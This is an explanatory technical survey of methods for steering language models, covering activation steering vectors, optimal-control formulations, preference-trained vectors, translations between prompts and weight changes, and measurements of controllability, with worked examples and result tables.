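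The method replaces each activation h with h + α(T(h) − h), where α is between 0 and 1, so at full strength (α = 1) the result is T(h). It fits the layers in order. Once the first layer's map is in place, the researchers run the model again and use the changed activations to fit the second layer's map.

Treating each activation separately takes little computation, but it ignores how activations combine. Transport moves the activations of the three negative reviews to (5, 4), (6, 2) and (7, 3). Each coordinate now has exactly the values found in the positive reviews, but only the pair (7, 3) matches a positive review.

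### Planning the additions across layers

A change at one layer passes through all the later ones, which can amplify or cancel it. Suppose the final activation must rise by 4, and the last layer doubles any change it receives. Adding 4 after that layer is a change with a squared length of 16, while adding 2 before it produces the same rise with a squared length of 4. Adding 1.6 before the layer and 0.8 after it gives the smallest total squared length, 3.2.

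Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, plan the additions for all layers in this way. Let z_k be the activations of the last token at layer k, F_k the computation of that layer and u_k the addition. Then

z_{k+1} = F_k(z_k) + u_k

In control theory, z is the state of a system and u is its input. Their method, Activation-LQR, replaces each layer with a linear approximation and solves

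minimise Σ ( δ_kᵀ Q_k δ_k + u_kᵀ R_k u_k ) subject to δ_{k+1} = A_k δ_k + u_k

Here δ_k is the gap between the activations and their target, and the sum includes the final gap. The matrix A_k is the layer's Jacobian, which shows how a small change in each input affects each output. Q_k sets the penalty for missing the target, and R_k sets the penalty for intervening.

This is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem with an exact solution, u_k = −K_k δ_k. The matrices K_k come from working backwards from the last layer, where S equals Q:

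K_k = ( S_{k+1} + R_k )⁻¹ S_{k+1} A_k

S_k = Q_k + A_kᵀ [ S_{k+1} − S_{k+1}( S_{k+1} + R_k )⁻¹ S_{k+1} ] A_k

S_k gives the total future cost of a gap at layer k. Much like the value function in decoding, it sums up the later consequences of a choice at the current step.

The target direction comes from the difference of means. At each layer, the method measures how far the activations extend in that direction and compares this with a level the user chooses. It then adds an amount proportional to the gap, so a response already close to that level gets only a small adjustment.

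Recomputing the Jacobians for every token would be too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, around the average activations of the wanted examples. This works only if a layer responds to changes in a similar way whatever the prompt. They compared Jacobians from arbitrary prompts in Gemma-2-2B and found a similarity of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the early and late layers. Similarity was lower in the middle layers, so the approximation is weakest there.

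Their main experiment used 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with five runs per model. They compared Activation-LQR with seven other steering methods, or three for the largest model:

| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Lowest among the other methods | Activation-LQR | Perplexity before and after Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.18% | 8.95, 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.56% | 0.12% | 6.74, 8.35 |
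| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 8.30, 9.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61, 8.83 |

Activation-LQR cut toxicity by a factor of 17 to 43. On Llama-3-8B, toxic continuations fell from 51 per thousand to about one. On the two Qwen models, its lead over the best alternative was smaller than the variation between runs. But the best alternative on Qwen2.5-14B, a vector from a single pair of prompts, lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 79% to 61%. Activation-LQR lowered it by one point.

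Skifstad and colleagues also built a simpler controller with the same targets but no model of the later layers. It left 0.66% of Llama-3-8B's continuations toxic, so the planning seems to help.

In a second test, on questions that invite common misconceptions, Activation-LQR had the best combined score for truthful and informative answers on all four models. On Qwen2.5-32B, the score rose from 55 to 85, compared with 79 for the simpler controller. However, the penalty on the size of the additions did not prevent damage to unrelated answers. MMLU scores fell from 83% to 75% on that model and from 79% to 72% on Qwen2.5-14B.

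Zhao and colleagues treat the single addition h + αv as one large step along a path defined by the differential equation dh/dt = v(h), where t is the steering strength. Their method, ODESteer, takes many small steps instead, all at one layer, so the direction can change as h moves. If v doesn't depend on h, as with the difference of means, the small steps add up to the large one.

In one method, the direction of the change comes from a barrier function, which is positive for wanted activations and negative for unwanted ones. If the function always rises along a path, the path can't leave the wanted region once inside it. The barrier is an estimate of ln( p₊(h)/p₋(h) ) that allows curved boundaries between wanted and unwanted activations.

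For the first activation in the example, Gaussian distributions with the recorded means and variances give a push of 8.25 − 1.125a. The push is 6 at a = 2 and falls to zero at a ≈ 7.3, where the steering stops automatically. This point is above all three positive values because the method moves the activation to where it is most distinctively positive, whereas transport moves it towards typical positive values. In Skifstad and colleagues' truthfulness test, ODESteer came second on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-14B.

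### Training the vector on preferences

A vector v can also be the only trainable part of a model. Gradient descent then adjusts v according to the probabilities of output texts, passing the gradient back through the frozen layers. The simplest objective is a supervised one, which maximises the probability of example texts that have the desired property.

Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) adapts direct preference optimisation. Let p_v be the model with v added, y₊ a text with the property and y₋ one without it. The loss for each pair is

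−ln σ( dβ [ ln( p_{dv}(y₊ | x)/p0(y₊ | x) ) − ln( p_{dv}(y₋ | x)/p0(y₋ | x) ) ] )

where d is randomly 1 or −1. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector and favours the other text, so that one vector can both add and remove the property. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used this loss with β = 0.1 to train 32 vectors that make Llama models more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The final choice of vector balanced the strength of its effect against the loss of coherence.

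BiPO inherits a penalty for departing from the base model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue against this penalty in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. If the task is to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, the base model gives every good answer a tiny probability, so staying close to the base model makes the task harder. Their objective, RePS, compares the two texts' probabilities without dividing by p0. It also gives more weight to the wanted text when the base model considers it unlikely.

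The methods were tested on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. Each of 500 concepts had 72 training pairs. A judge model rated how well each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
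|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Supervised training | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |

Supervised training and RePS scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. A written prompt still scored higher on the 9-billion-parameter model, and scored higher than RePS on Gemma-3-27B (1.547 to 1.269).

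The penalty that Wu and colleagues argue against may not be the only reason for BiPO's low scores, because RePS differs from BiPO in other ways too. It trains with a different range of strengths, corrects for the length of the texts and treats the negative direction differently. AxBench scores also don't reward staying close to the base model, except through fluency and relevance. Adding only the division by p0 back to RePS would be a fairer test of the penalty.

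After training these vectors, one still has to search for the right α. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train α and v together. This makes the search easier, though it doesn't enlarge the control family, since only the product αv matters. Adam, a common optimiser, changes every number by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Bao and colleagues calculate that, for n activations, the learning rate should scale as √n for α and as 1/√n for v.

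They also add the vector to only the first two and last two prompt tokens, and to none of the generated tokens. This barely changed the AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B (0.905). On Qwen2.5-32B, the score was 1.102, compared with 0.947 for RePS and 1.060 for a written prompt.

### Distance in activations and distance in outputs

The least-squares, transport and control formulations share a weakness. They penalise the distance that activations move, while the objective J penalises the KL divergence between output distributions. For a small change δ in the activations, the two are related by

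KL( p(· | h + δ) ‖ p(· | h) ) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = Lᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )L

Here p is the vector of next-token probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of these probabilities, and L is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to h. There is no linear term because the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0. Squared distance is a good substitute for KL divergence only if G is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that all directions affect the output about equally.

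Suppose the next token is either praise or a complaint, with equal probability, and changing two activations by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the gap between the two tokens' logits by 4δ₁ + 0.4δ₂. Moving the first activation by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.02 nats, while moving the second by the same amount gives about 0.0002. Skifstad and colleagues found that a few directions dominated the Jacobians they sampled, which suggests that real layers are similarly uneven.

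This approximation also shows what J itself recommends for small changes. If g is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to h, the best change maximises gᵀδ − (β/2) δᵀGδ, which gives

δ = G⁻¹g / β

when G is invertible. The best change favours directions that raise the reward without disturbing the output much. Activation-LQR could include this by using G to set the price R_k of each addition, but Skifstad and colleagues choose R_k by tuning.

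The approximation is inaccurate for large changes, especially when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Suppose the base model gives the right digit in a calculation a probability of 99.9%, and steering raises a wrong digit's logit by 8 relative to the right one's. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.03 nats, but the right digit's probability drops to 25% and the actual divergence is 4.6 nats. A direction that looks harmless because the model is confident can therefore do great damage if the steering vector is long enough.

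Small divergences also add up, because the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.02 nats per token, the total for a 200-token review is 4 nats. Steering earlier tokens also changes the information that later tokens receive through attention.

Even training on output preferences controls the divergence only on prompts like those in the training data. Bao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B school mathematics problems while steering it towards unrelated concepts. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 7% when they added a preference-trained vector at every token, but only to 79% when they added such a vector at four prompt tokens. When they instead asked for the concept in a written prompt, accuracy was 93%.

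A large gap between the two groups of examples doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output either. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The separation between the positive and negative examples barely correlated (−0.045) with how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. Their description doesn't make clear whether they measured this separation in the activations or in trait scores, so the result is only suggestive.

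### One vector for every prompt

Matching the target distribution requires different changes in different contexts. After "The food was", the probability of "excellent" should rise and that of "terrible" should fall. After "The restaurant opened in", the probabilities of different years should barely change, because the year has little effect on whether the review ends up positive. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same vector to the activations in both contexts.

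*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error from using one steering vector for every prompt. The method starts from changes to the weights, which give a different steering direction d_m for each prompt m. The single vector v that minimises the average of ‖d_m − v‖² is the mean of the d_m, and the remaining error is their variance. If d_m is (4, 1) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another, the shared vector is (2, 1), which is too weak for the first prompt and too strong for the second. If the two vectors are exact opposites, the shared vector is zero.

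Kunda and colleagues also prove that this error is at most C²D²/2, where D is the largest distance between the activations of any two prompts and C is the fastest rate at which the needed direction changes as the activations change. A shared vector therefore works best for a narrow set of prompts, or for a property that needs much the same change for every prompt. This is again an error in activations, so a small one can still matter if the output is sensitive to changes in that direction.

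The addition can instead depend on the activations, as it does in Activation-LQR, which measures the gap to its target. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng et al., 2026) applies this idea to refusals. It uses linear regression to fit an addition that pushes the model towards refusing malicious prompts, under the constraint that harmless prompts receive almost no push. In tests with several kinds of attack, this made models safer and largely preserved their general abilities.

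## Can prompts, activations and weights be written in one form?

There are two ways to read this question, and one of them has an easy answer. Whatever a method changes, it produces some distribution q over texts, whose score on J falls short of the target's by β KL(q ‖ p*). Prompts, steering vectors, new weights and decoding rules are then different control families for one problem, with a shared objective. (Many methods search with some other objective, such as the least-squares problem behind the difference of means, but one can still score the result on J.)

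The harder question is whether a given prompt can be translated into a steering vector or a change of weights that has the same effect on the model's computation. If two interventions give the same next-token probabilities after every possible beginning, they produce the same distribution over texts and therefore have the same J. But two interventions can have the same J and produce different distributions. In the earlier pizza example, the model that writes almost only about pizza has the same shortfall as the one that writes almost only about soup. A shared objective is enough to compare methods, but replacing one method with another requires a translation.

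### What each change adds to one layer

Xu and colleagues start from the operation Wh + b, which recurs throughout the network, and write interventions as changes to its weights:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here ΔW and Δb are the changes, and m₁ and m₂ set their strengths. Subtracting the original output leaves what the intervention adds to the activations:

Δh = m₁ΔW h + m₂Δb

Full retraining of a layer can change both W and b. LoRA changes only W, and restricts the change ΔW to a product BA of two thin matrices, where B has r columns and A has r rows. A steering vector changes only b. The last column of the table is for a layer with 2,000 input activations and 2,000 output activations, with r = 8.

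| Change | What it adds to the activations | Number of parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight change | m(ΔW h + Δb) | d_in × d_out + d_out | 4,002,000 |
| LoRA of rank r | m BAh | r × (d_in + d_out) | 32,000 |
| Steering vector | m Δb | d_out | 2,000 |

The important difference is whether h appears in the second column. A steering vector adds the same vector to every token it acts on, while a weight change adds a vector that depends on the token's own activations. A full weight change can therefore reproduce any steering vector, but a steering vector can reproduce a weight change only if ΔW h is the same for every h. LoRA has no bias term, but it can still reproduce a steering vector v if there is a direction u in which all activations have the same value, say uᵀh = 1. The rank-one change vuᵀ then adds v(uᵀh) = v for every h.

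Xu and colleagues also found that the effects of all three kinds of change follow similar curves as the change gets stronger, which gives the common form some empirical support.

The relationship is more complicated for a whole transformer block, which consists of attention followed by a small network of ordinary layers called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A skip connection carries the MLP's input x around it and adds it to the output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its input. The two have nearly the same effect, except that changing the input can't reproduce a change to the MLP's last matrix. Steering after the MLP can supply that missing part.

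But steering and retraining can still express different functions. Suppose the block computes x + F(x), where F is the MLP, and that retraining can only rescale F(x), while steering after the block can only rescale the sum. Let x be a single number, with F(x) = x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The block then turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is. If the task requires outputs of 3 and −1 for these inputs, retraining can double F(x). Steering can't produce them, because it would have to multiply the first output by 1.5 and the second by 1. If the task requires 4 and −2, steering can double both outputs, but retraining can't change the output for −1.

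The steering in this comparison is more flexible than a fixed vector, since what it adds depends on h. In Adila and colleagues' experiments, it came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full retraining on average, with 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Training weights and steering together beat either alone by up to 3.8%, but joint training barely helped without a constraint to stop the two from learning the same thing.

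### Moving a prompt into the weights

A prompt changes h, because attention carries information from the prompt's tokens to later ones. It doesn't change W or b, so it doesn't obviously fit the affine form. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that changing the first weight matrix of the MLP can compensate exactly for deleting part of the context.

For the token that the model is processing, let a be the output of attention without the deleted text and a_C the output with it. The MLP starts by computing Wa + b, and the aim is to get from a what the original model gets from a_C. If a isn't zero, the smallest change to W that does this (the one with the smallest sum of squared entries) is

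ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the token patch. To prove that it works, substitute it and use aᵀa = ‖a‖²:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = Wa_C

The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as before and gives the same output. The token patch is the smallest change that does this. The requirement completely determines a solution's effect along a, and the patch has only that effect. Any other solution also has an effect at right angles to a, which makes the matrix larger. Because the patch acts only along a, it has rank one and does nothing to an activation vector at right angles to a.

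For example, let W be the identity matrix, with a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), and the patch is a matrix with a single entry of 1 at the lower left and zeros elsewhere. It adds the first activation to the second. For this token, one could get the same result by shifting the bias by (0, 1). For other activations, the patch and the bias shift differ:

| Activation | With the token patch | With the bias shift |
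|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A real block also has the skip connection, which would still pass on a instead of a_C, so the full theorem also adds a vector to the output. Dherin and colleagues point out that the matrix resembles the edits researchers use to change a single fact in a model, and that the vector resembles a steering vector. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the activations with the context differed from those with the patches by about 10^−6.

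Many current models have no bias that could absorb the extra vector. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and others, including models that send each token through only a few of their many MLPs. In Gemma, the vector goes into a set of trained factors that scale the MLP's output. To patch a deep model, they run it with the full prompt and record the activations after every block. They then remove the prompt and patch the blocks in order, so that each reproduces its recorded output.

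One test used a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With new patches for every token and no prompt, the model chose the same tokens as the original in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it agreed on only 87.5% of the tokens, because the scaling factors involve division by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch restored agreement to 100%. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model when the prompt included an image.

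### How much does an exact patch prove?

This result is weaker than a proof that a prompt is a weight change. The patch has to satisfy only one equation for one activation vector, and a matrix with millions of entries can do so in infinitely many ways. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge this freedom and mention that the last layer could in theory absorb the whole prompt. The patch has rank one because it is the smallest matrix that sends one given vector to another. It would have rank one even if the prompt were a string of random characters, so the rank isn't evidence of anything special about instructions.

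Computing the patch also requires a_C, which comes from running the model with the text that the patch replaces. Each patch works for only one token. At the next token, a and a_C change, so the model needs a different patch, which in the Mars test had to account for the forecast so far as well as the prompt. Translating a fixed prompt exactly therefore takes a series of weight changes that depends on the text as the model writes it. The theorem therefore doesn't put prompts in the same control family as fixed weight changes.

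Dherin and colleagues also use the patches to describe how a model learns from examples in its prompt. The patch changes as the model reads more of the prompt, and they write these changes as steps of gradient descent. They concede that any series of additive changes can be written this way, given a suitable loss at each step. A special case is more informative. With simplified attention and hand-picked weights, a prompt of solved regression examples has exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the squared error for those examples. In a trained transformer, the patches also pointed in much the same direction as the weight changes from actual training on the examples. So a transformer could learn from its prompt in this way, but as Goldwaser and colleagues stress, the equivalence doesn't show that it does.

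### One patch for every token

A more useful translation would work for every token. Dherin and colleagues tried out a fixed patch on linear regression, and Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed it for language models. They run a model on example texts with and without an instruction. For the i-th of n tokens, let a_i be the output of attention without the instruction and δ_i the change that the instruction makes. The fixed vector and matrix with the smallest squared errors are

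vector = (1/n) Σ δ_i

matrix = ( Σ Wδ_i a_iᵀ ) ( Σ a_i a_iᵀ )⁻¹

The vector is the average activation with the instruction minus the average without it. The previous section justified this difference of means on other grounds. It is also the best constant substitute for a prompt, again measured by squared error in the activations.

The fixed matrix can do better than the fixed vector because its effect depends on the token. In the example where W is the identity, suppose the instruction adds (0, 1) to the activation (1, 0) and nothing to the activation (0, 1). The earlier token patch reproduces both changes, so it is also the best fixed matrix. The best fixed vector is (0, 0.5), which is wrong for both activations.

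Suppose a third token has activation (1, 1), and the instruction adds nothing to it. No matrix can produce the correct change for all three tokens, because the change it adds to (1, 1) is always the sum of the changes it adds to the other two. The best compromise changes the second activation by 0.67, −0.33 and 0.33 for the three tokens, whereas the correct changes are 1, 0 and 0. A matrix can match at most as many independent activation vectors as it has columns. With more tokens than that, it generally has to compromise. With fewer, it can fit them all exactly and still produce the wrong changes for new tokens.

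Mazzawi and colleagues tested fixed patches on Gemma 3 1B, mostly computing them from five or ten examples:

| Task | With the prompt | With the patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words (similarity score) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words (similarity score) | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Match countries and capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |
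| Look up one of 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |

For simple instructions, then, a fixed patch can replace the prompt almost completely. It also worked fairly well for rewriting toxic comments, reducing toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, while the prompt reduced it to 6.7%. But the patch's rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions than the prompt's were (62.2 against 68.1).

The result for capitals is surprisingly poor, since the model already knew most of the answers and the patch only had to convey the question. The researchers computed that patch from five examples, so using more might help. The patch for the invented entries had a clearer problem. It had fitted both the information and the wording of the questions used to compute it, so accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% when the researchers reworded those questions. A prompt that lists the entries can be written without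 knowing how people will ask about them.

### Turning weight changes into vectors

It is also possible to start with a weight change and look for a steering vector that does the same thing. Kunda and colleagues do this with LoRA. Let s be the strength of the weight change and h(s) the activations it produces at some layer. For small s,

h(s) = h(0) + s · dh/ds + error

where the derivative, taken at s = 0, is the steering vector for that prompt. By Taylor's theorem, the error is at most s²/2 times a bound on the second derivatives between 0 and s. Averaging the derivatives over prompts then gives one vector for all of them, which adds the error described in the previous section.

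Suppose a weight change makes two successive layers each multiply an activation by 1 + s. If the activation starts at 1, it ends at (1 + s)², or 1 + 2s + s². The vector includes only the 2s term of the change. At s = 0.1, the true change is 0.21 and the vector gives 0.20. At s = 1, the true change is 3 and the vector gives 2. People normally train a LoRA change for use at full strength, where the approximation is least reliable.

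To test the method, Kunda and colleagues trained LoRA changes for three styles on three small models. The styles were answering through an elaborate analogy, using bullet points and writing in archaic language. They then tried every combination of styles:

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA changes added together, all layers | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
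| First-order vectors, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Best other steering method on average, one layer | 1.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 30.3% |

The vectors did better on average than those from five existing steering methods, but they lost much of the effect of the weight changes. The results don't show how much of this loss comes from the approximation, because the weight changes acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The loss was greatest for analogies, perhaps because each question needs a different analogy, which a constant vector can't supply.

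Kunda and colleagues also added correction terms to the combined weight changes, partly to keep the second derivatives small. This raised the average to 46.4% for the vectors and 79.9% for the weights. The vectors improved more than the weights, as they should if the error bound is a good guide to the quality of the translation. But nearly all of the vectors' improvement came from one model. On the other two, they gained only 1.8 and 0.2 percentage points.

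### Describing a prompt as steering

One can also measure a prompt's steering effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) have a model write a response to a prompt with an added instruction. They then run the same response through the model without the instruction and, at a given layer, subtract these activations from the original ones, token by token. By definition, adding the differences back reproduces the instruction's effect at that layer.

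The instruction is equivalent to a fixed steering vector if all the differences have the same direction and length. But when Heyman and Vandeputte instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the lengths varied greatly. The instruction strongly changed the activations of some tokens and barely affected others. Adding a vector of the same strength to every token is therefore a poor imitation of a prompt.

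They keep the single direction v but let the strength depend on the activations:

h′ = h + α max(0, wᵀh + c) v

Training sets v, w and c to imitate the instruction's effect. Whenever wᵀh + c is positive, the formula adds αv(wᵀh) + αcv, which is a rank-one weight change plus a steering vector. This fits the affine form except for the maximum, which switches the steering off for some tokens. The method did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge that the assumption of a single direction fails for some instructions.

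Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, look for a way to translate an instruction token into a change in activations inside attention. Attention assigns each earlier token a weight and a value, and returns the weighted average of the values. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 0, and the rest of the request has weight 4 and value 1. Adding an instruction token with weight 3 and value 4 gives an average of (0 + 4 + 12)/8 = 2. Without the instruction token, changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 3 gives the same average, since (4 + 12)/8 = 2. Zhu and Zhu prove that a single shift in the last token's activations can make both changes, provided that some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value.

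However, the weights differ for each later token that uses this information. For one such token, the instruction token might have weight 1 instead of 3. The last token would then need a value of 2, but the shift has already set it to 3. Zhu and Zhu describe a set of cases in which the same shift still works exactly, and prove that outside this set the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error also tended to grow with the number of instruction tokens.

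The proof covers one layer with the other activations held fixed, so it doesn't establish an equivalence for a model generating text freely. Still, Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last prompt token often had much of the effect of steering every token. In one case, it led the model to begin with "Sorry" and then refuse a dangerous request without further steering. The experiments don't show whether the altered activations kept influencing the later tokens or the model simply continued as text beginning with "Sorry" usually does.

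### Prompts and vectors as shifts in log-odds

Instead of matching activations, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare how prompts and vectors change a model's answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say, and read off the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". For each statement, one of the two answers fits a certain persona, such as a narcissist. They controlled the answers with up to 128 examples in the prompt and with a difference-of-means vector. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their formula is

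ln( p/(1 − p) ) = a₀ + a₁m + a₂N^k

where m is the strength of the vector and N is the number of examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the strength of the evidence. In this account, a₀ is the model's prior belief that the persona applies, the examples are evidence, and steering changes the prior. The term a₁m follows from assuming the log-odds are a linear function of the activations, wᵀh + c. Adding mv to h then raises the log-odds by m wᵀv, whatever h is.

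As an illustration, take a₀ = −4, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and k = 0.5:

| Vector strength | No examples | 4 examples | 9 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The model needs 16 examples to reach 50% without the vector and only 4 with it. The vector adds 10 percentage points with no examples and 46 with nine, although it adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases. Someone who tests a vector only on short prompts could therefore badly underestimate its effect on long ones.

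Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers for each of five personas, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The researchers also predicted how many examples it takes for the model to switch to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

A steering vector's effect can be written as a reward in the shared objective. A reward of λ for a yes-or-no property adds λ/β to the property's log-odds in the target distribution. A vector of strength m adds a₁m, so it has the same effect on the answer as a reward of βa₁m. This equivalence alone isn't impressive, because with only two possible answers, some reward can reproduce any change in probability. The stronger finding is that the vector's effect on the log-odds is roughly the same however many examples are in the prompt.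 That doesn't settle whether steering changes the prior, because a constant shift could equally be treated as a fixed amount of extra evidence.

The formula has only been fitted to average behaviour, and it fails when the steering is too strong. On one model, Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect. The formula also covers only choices between two alternatives, not whole texts. For example, a prompt and a vector could both make 90% of restaurant reviews positive, but one might produce varied reviews and the other the same review every time.

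### Decoding rules that look ahead

Some decoding rules fit the affine form. If the last layer computes the logits as Uh, sampling at temperature T is the same as replacing the matrix U with U/T. Adding a fixed bonus to the logits of certain words is the same as changing the layer's bias.

The exact rule for the next token looks ahead. It adds the logarithm of the value function V to each logit, and V depends on how the text might continue. For any one token, this is another shift of the bias, but as with the token patch, one has to know the right shift already, and estimating it is the hard part of decoding. Rejection sampling and best-of-n only choose among finished texts, so they don't change any next-token probabilities.

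Rejection sampling can't always be translated into a fixed change to the weights. It draws exactly from the filtered model, and according to proofs that Dymetman cites, standard language models can't match that distribution for some requirements. The shared objective still covers both methods, because one can measure how far the best available weights fall short of that distribution.

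## What can each method reach, and at what cost in quality?

A target distribution is of little use if no allowed setting comes near it. Someone who wants a story that is 30% formal can write down the target distribution, but the formula doesn't show whether any prompt will get a particular model to write such a story. Cheng and colleagues built GenCtrl, which Apple released in January 2026, to measure this. They treat a conversation as a control-theory system, with the user's messages as inputs and some measured property of the reply as the output.

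### Reachable and controllable values

Let f(y) be a measurement of a text, such as a classifier's formality score. For a starting prompt x₀, the reachable set is

R(x₀) = { f(y) : some setting in Φ leads the model from x₀ to y }

A set of values is controllable if the model can reach all of them from every starting prompt. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues require this for only 90% of starting prompts. If a conversation can open in four ways, and an instruction can produce a five-word sentence after only three of them, then a length of five words is reachable from those three openings but isn't controllable at the 90% level.

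A model can produce every value of an attribute without reliably producing the value requested. Cheng and colleagues call the ability to match requests calibration. Two of the image generators they tested, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

### How many samples are enough?

A model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking it can reach everything. GenCtrl therefore ignores values that come up too rarely. It sorts the scores into N bins and counts a bin as reachable if at least a share t of the sampled inputs lead to it. The chance that n samples all miss one such bin is at most (1 − t)^n, so the chance that they miss any of them is at most N(1 − t)^n. To keep this below an error rate δ, one needs

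n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ( −ln(1 − t) )

and at least N samples in any case. With 10 bins, a threshold of 0.05 and an error rate of 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The proof uses no facts about the model, so it covers any model and any kind of control.

Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on Gemma 3 4B, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the truth. Over 200 repetitions, about 40 samples already gave the promised reliability, so the bound asks for roughly 2.5 times too many. Lower thresholds are expensive. (The paper's own example, with 8 bins and a threshold of 0.001, asks for 2,204 samples. The formula gives 5,073, and the smaller figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.)

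Estimating controllability takes many more samples, because each starting prompt needs its own estimate and all the estimates have to be accurate at the same time. At the settings used in the experiments, the formulas give about 200 samples for each of about 60 starting prompts, or about 12,500 conversations in total.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the inputs were drawn. If one prompt in a thousand produces a completely informal story, that story counts as unreachable at a threshold of 0.05. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompt produces each extreme of formality, so when they call a model uncontrollable on this task, they mean that ordinary requests don't work. A prompt search looks for the rare prompts that this test excludes. In terms of the earlier split of the shortfall, GenCtrl shows what a user gets without searching, which can be far below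 the best J in Φ.

### What small models could reach

In the main experiments, Mistral-7B first wrote opening lines unrelated to the task. A user's message then requested a randomly drawn value and included five worked examples. If the reply missed that value, an automatic message gave the reply's actual value and repeated the request, for up to five turns. The table shows how much of the range was controllable.

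| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Part | All | All |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Less than Gemma | Less than Gemma | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Part | All | Part |

Gemma can control the formality of a story but can't reliably control whether a number is odd, so success on one task evidently doesn't predict success on another. When asked for long words, Qwen tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

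SmolLM3 usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but it still failed the controllability test. This can happen because controllability depends on the worst starting prompts, while accuracy is averaged over all of them. Suppose a model always produces the requested type of number after 85% of starting prompts and always produces an even number after the rest. If even and odd numbers are requested equally often, its accuracy is 92.5%, but it can reach odd numbers from only 85% of starting prompts, short of the required 90%.

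Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality in five turns. Feedback helped less than one might expect. For example, Qwen was asked for a story that was 96.31% formal and wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. When told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay" and then back to "at once".

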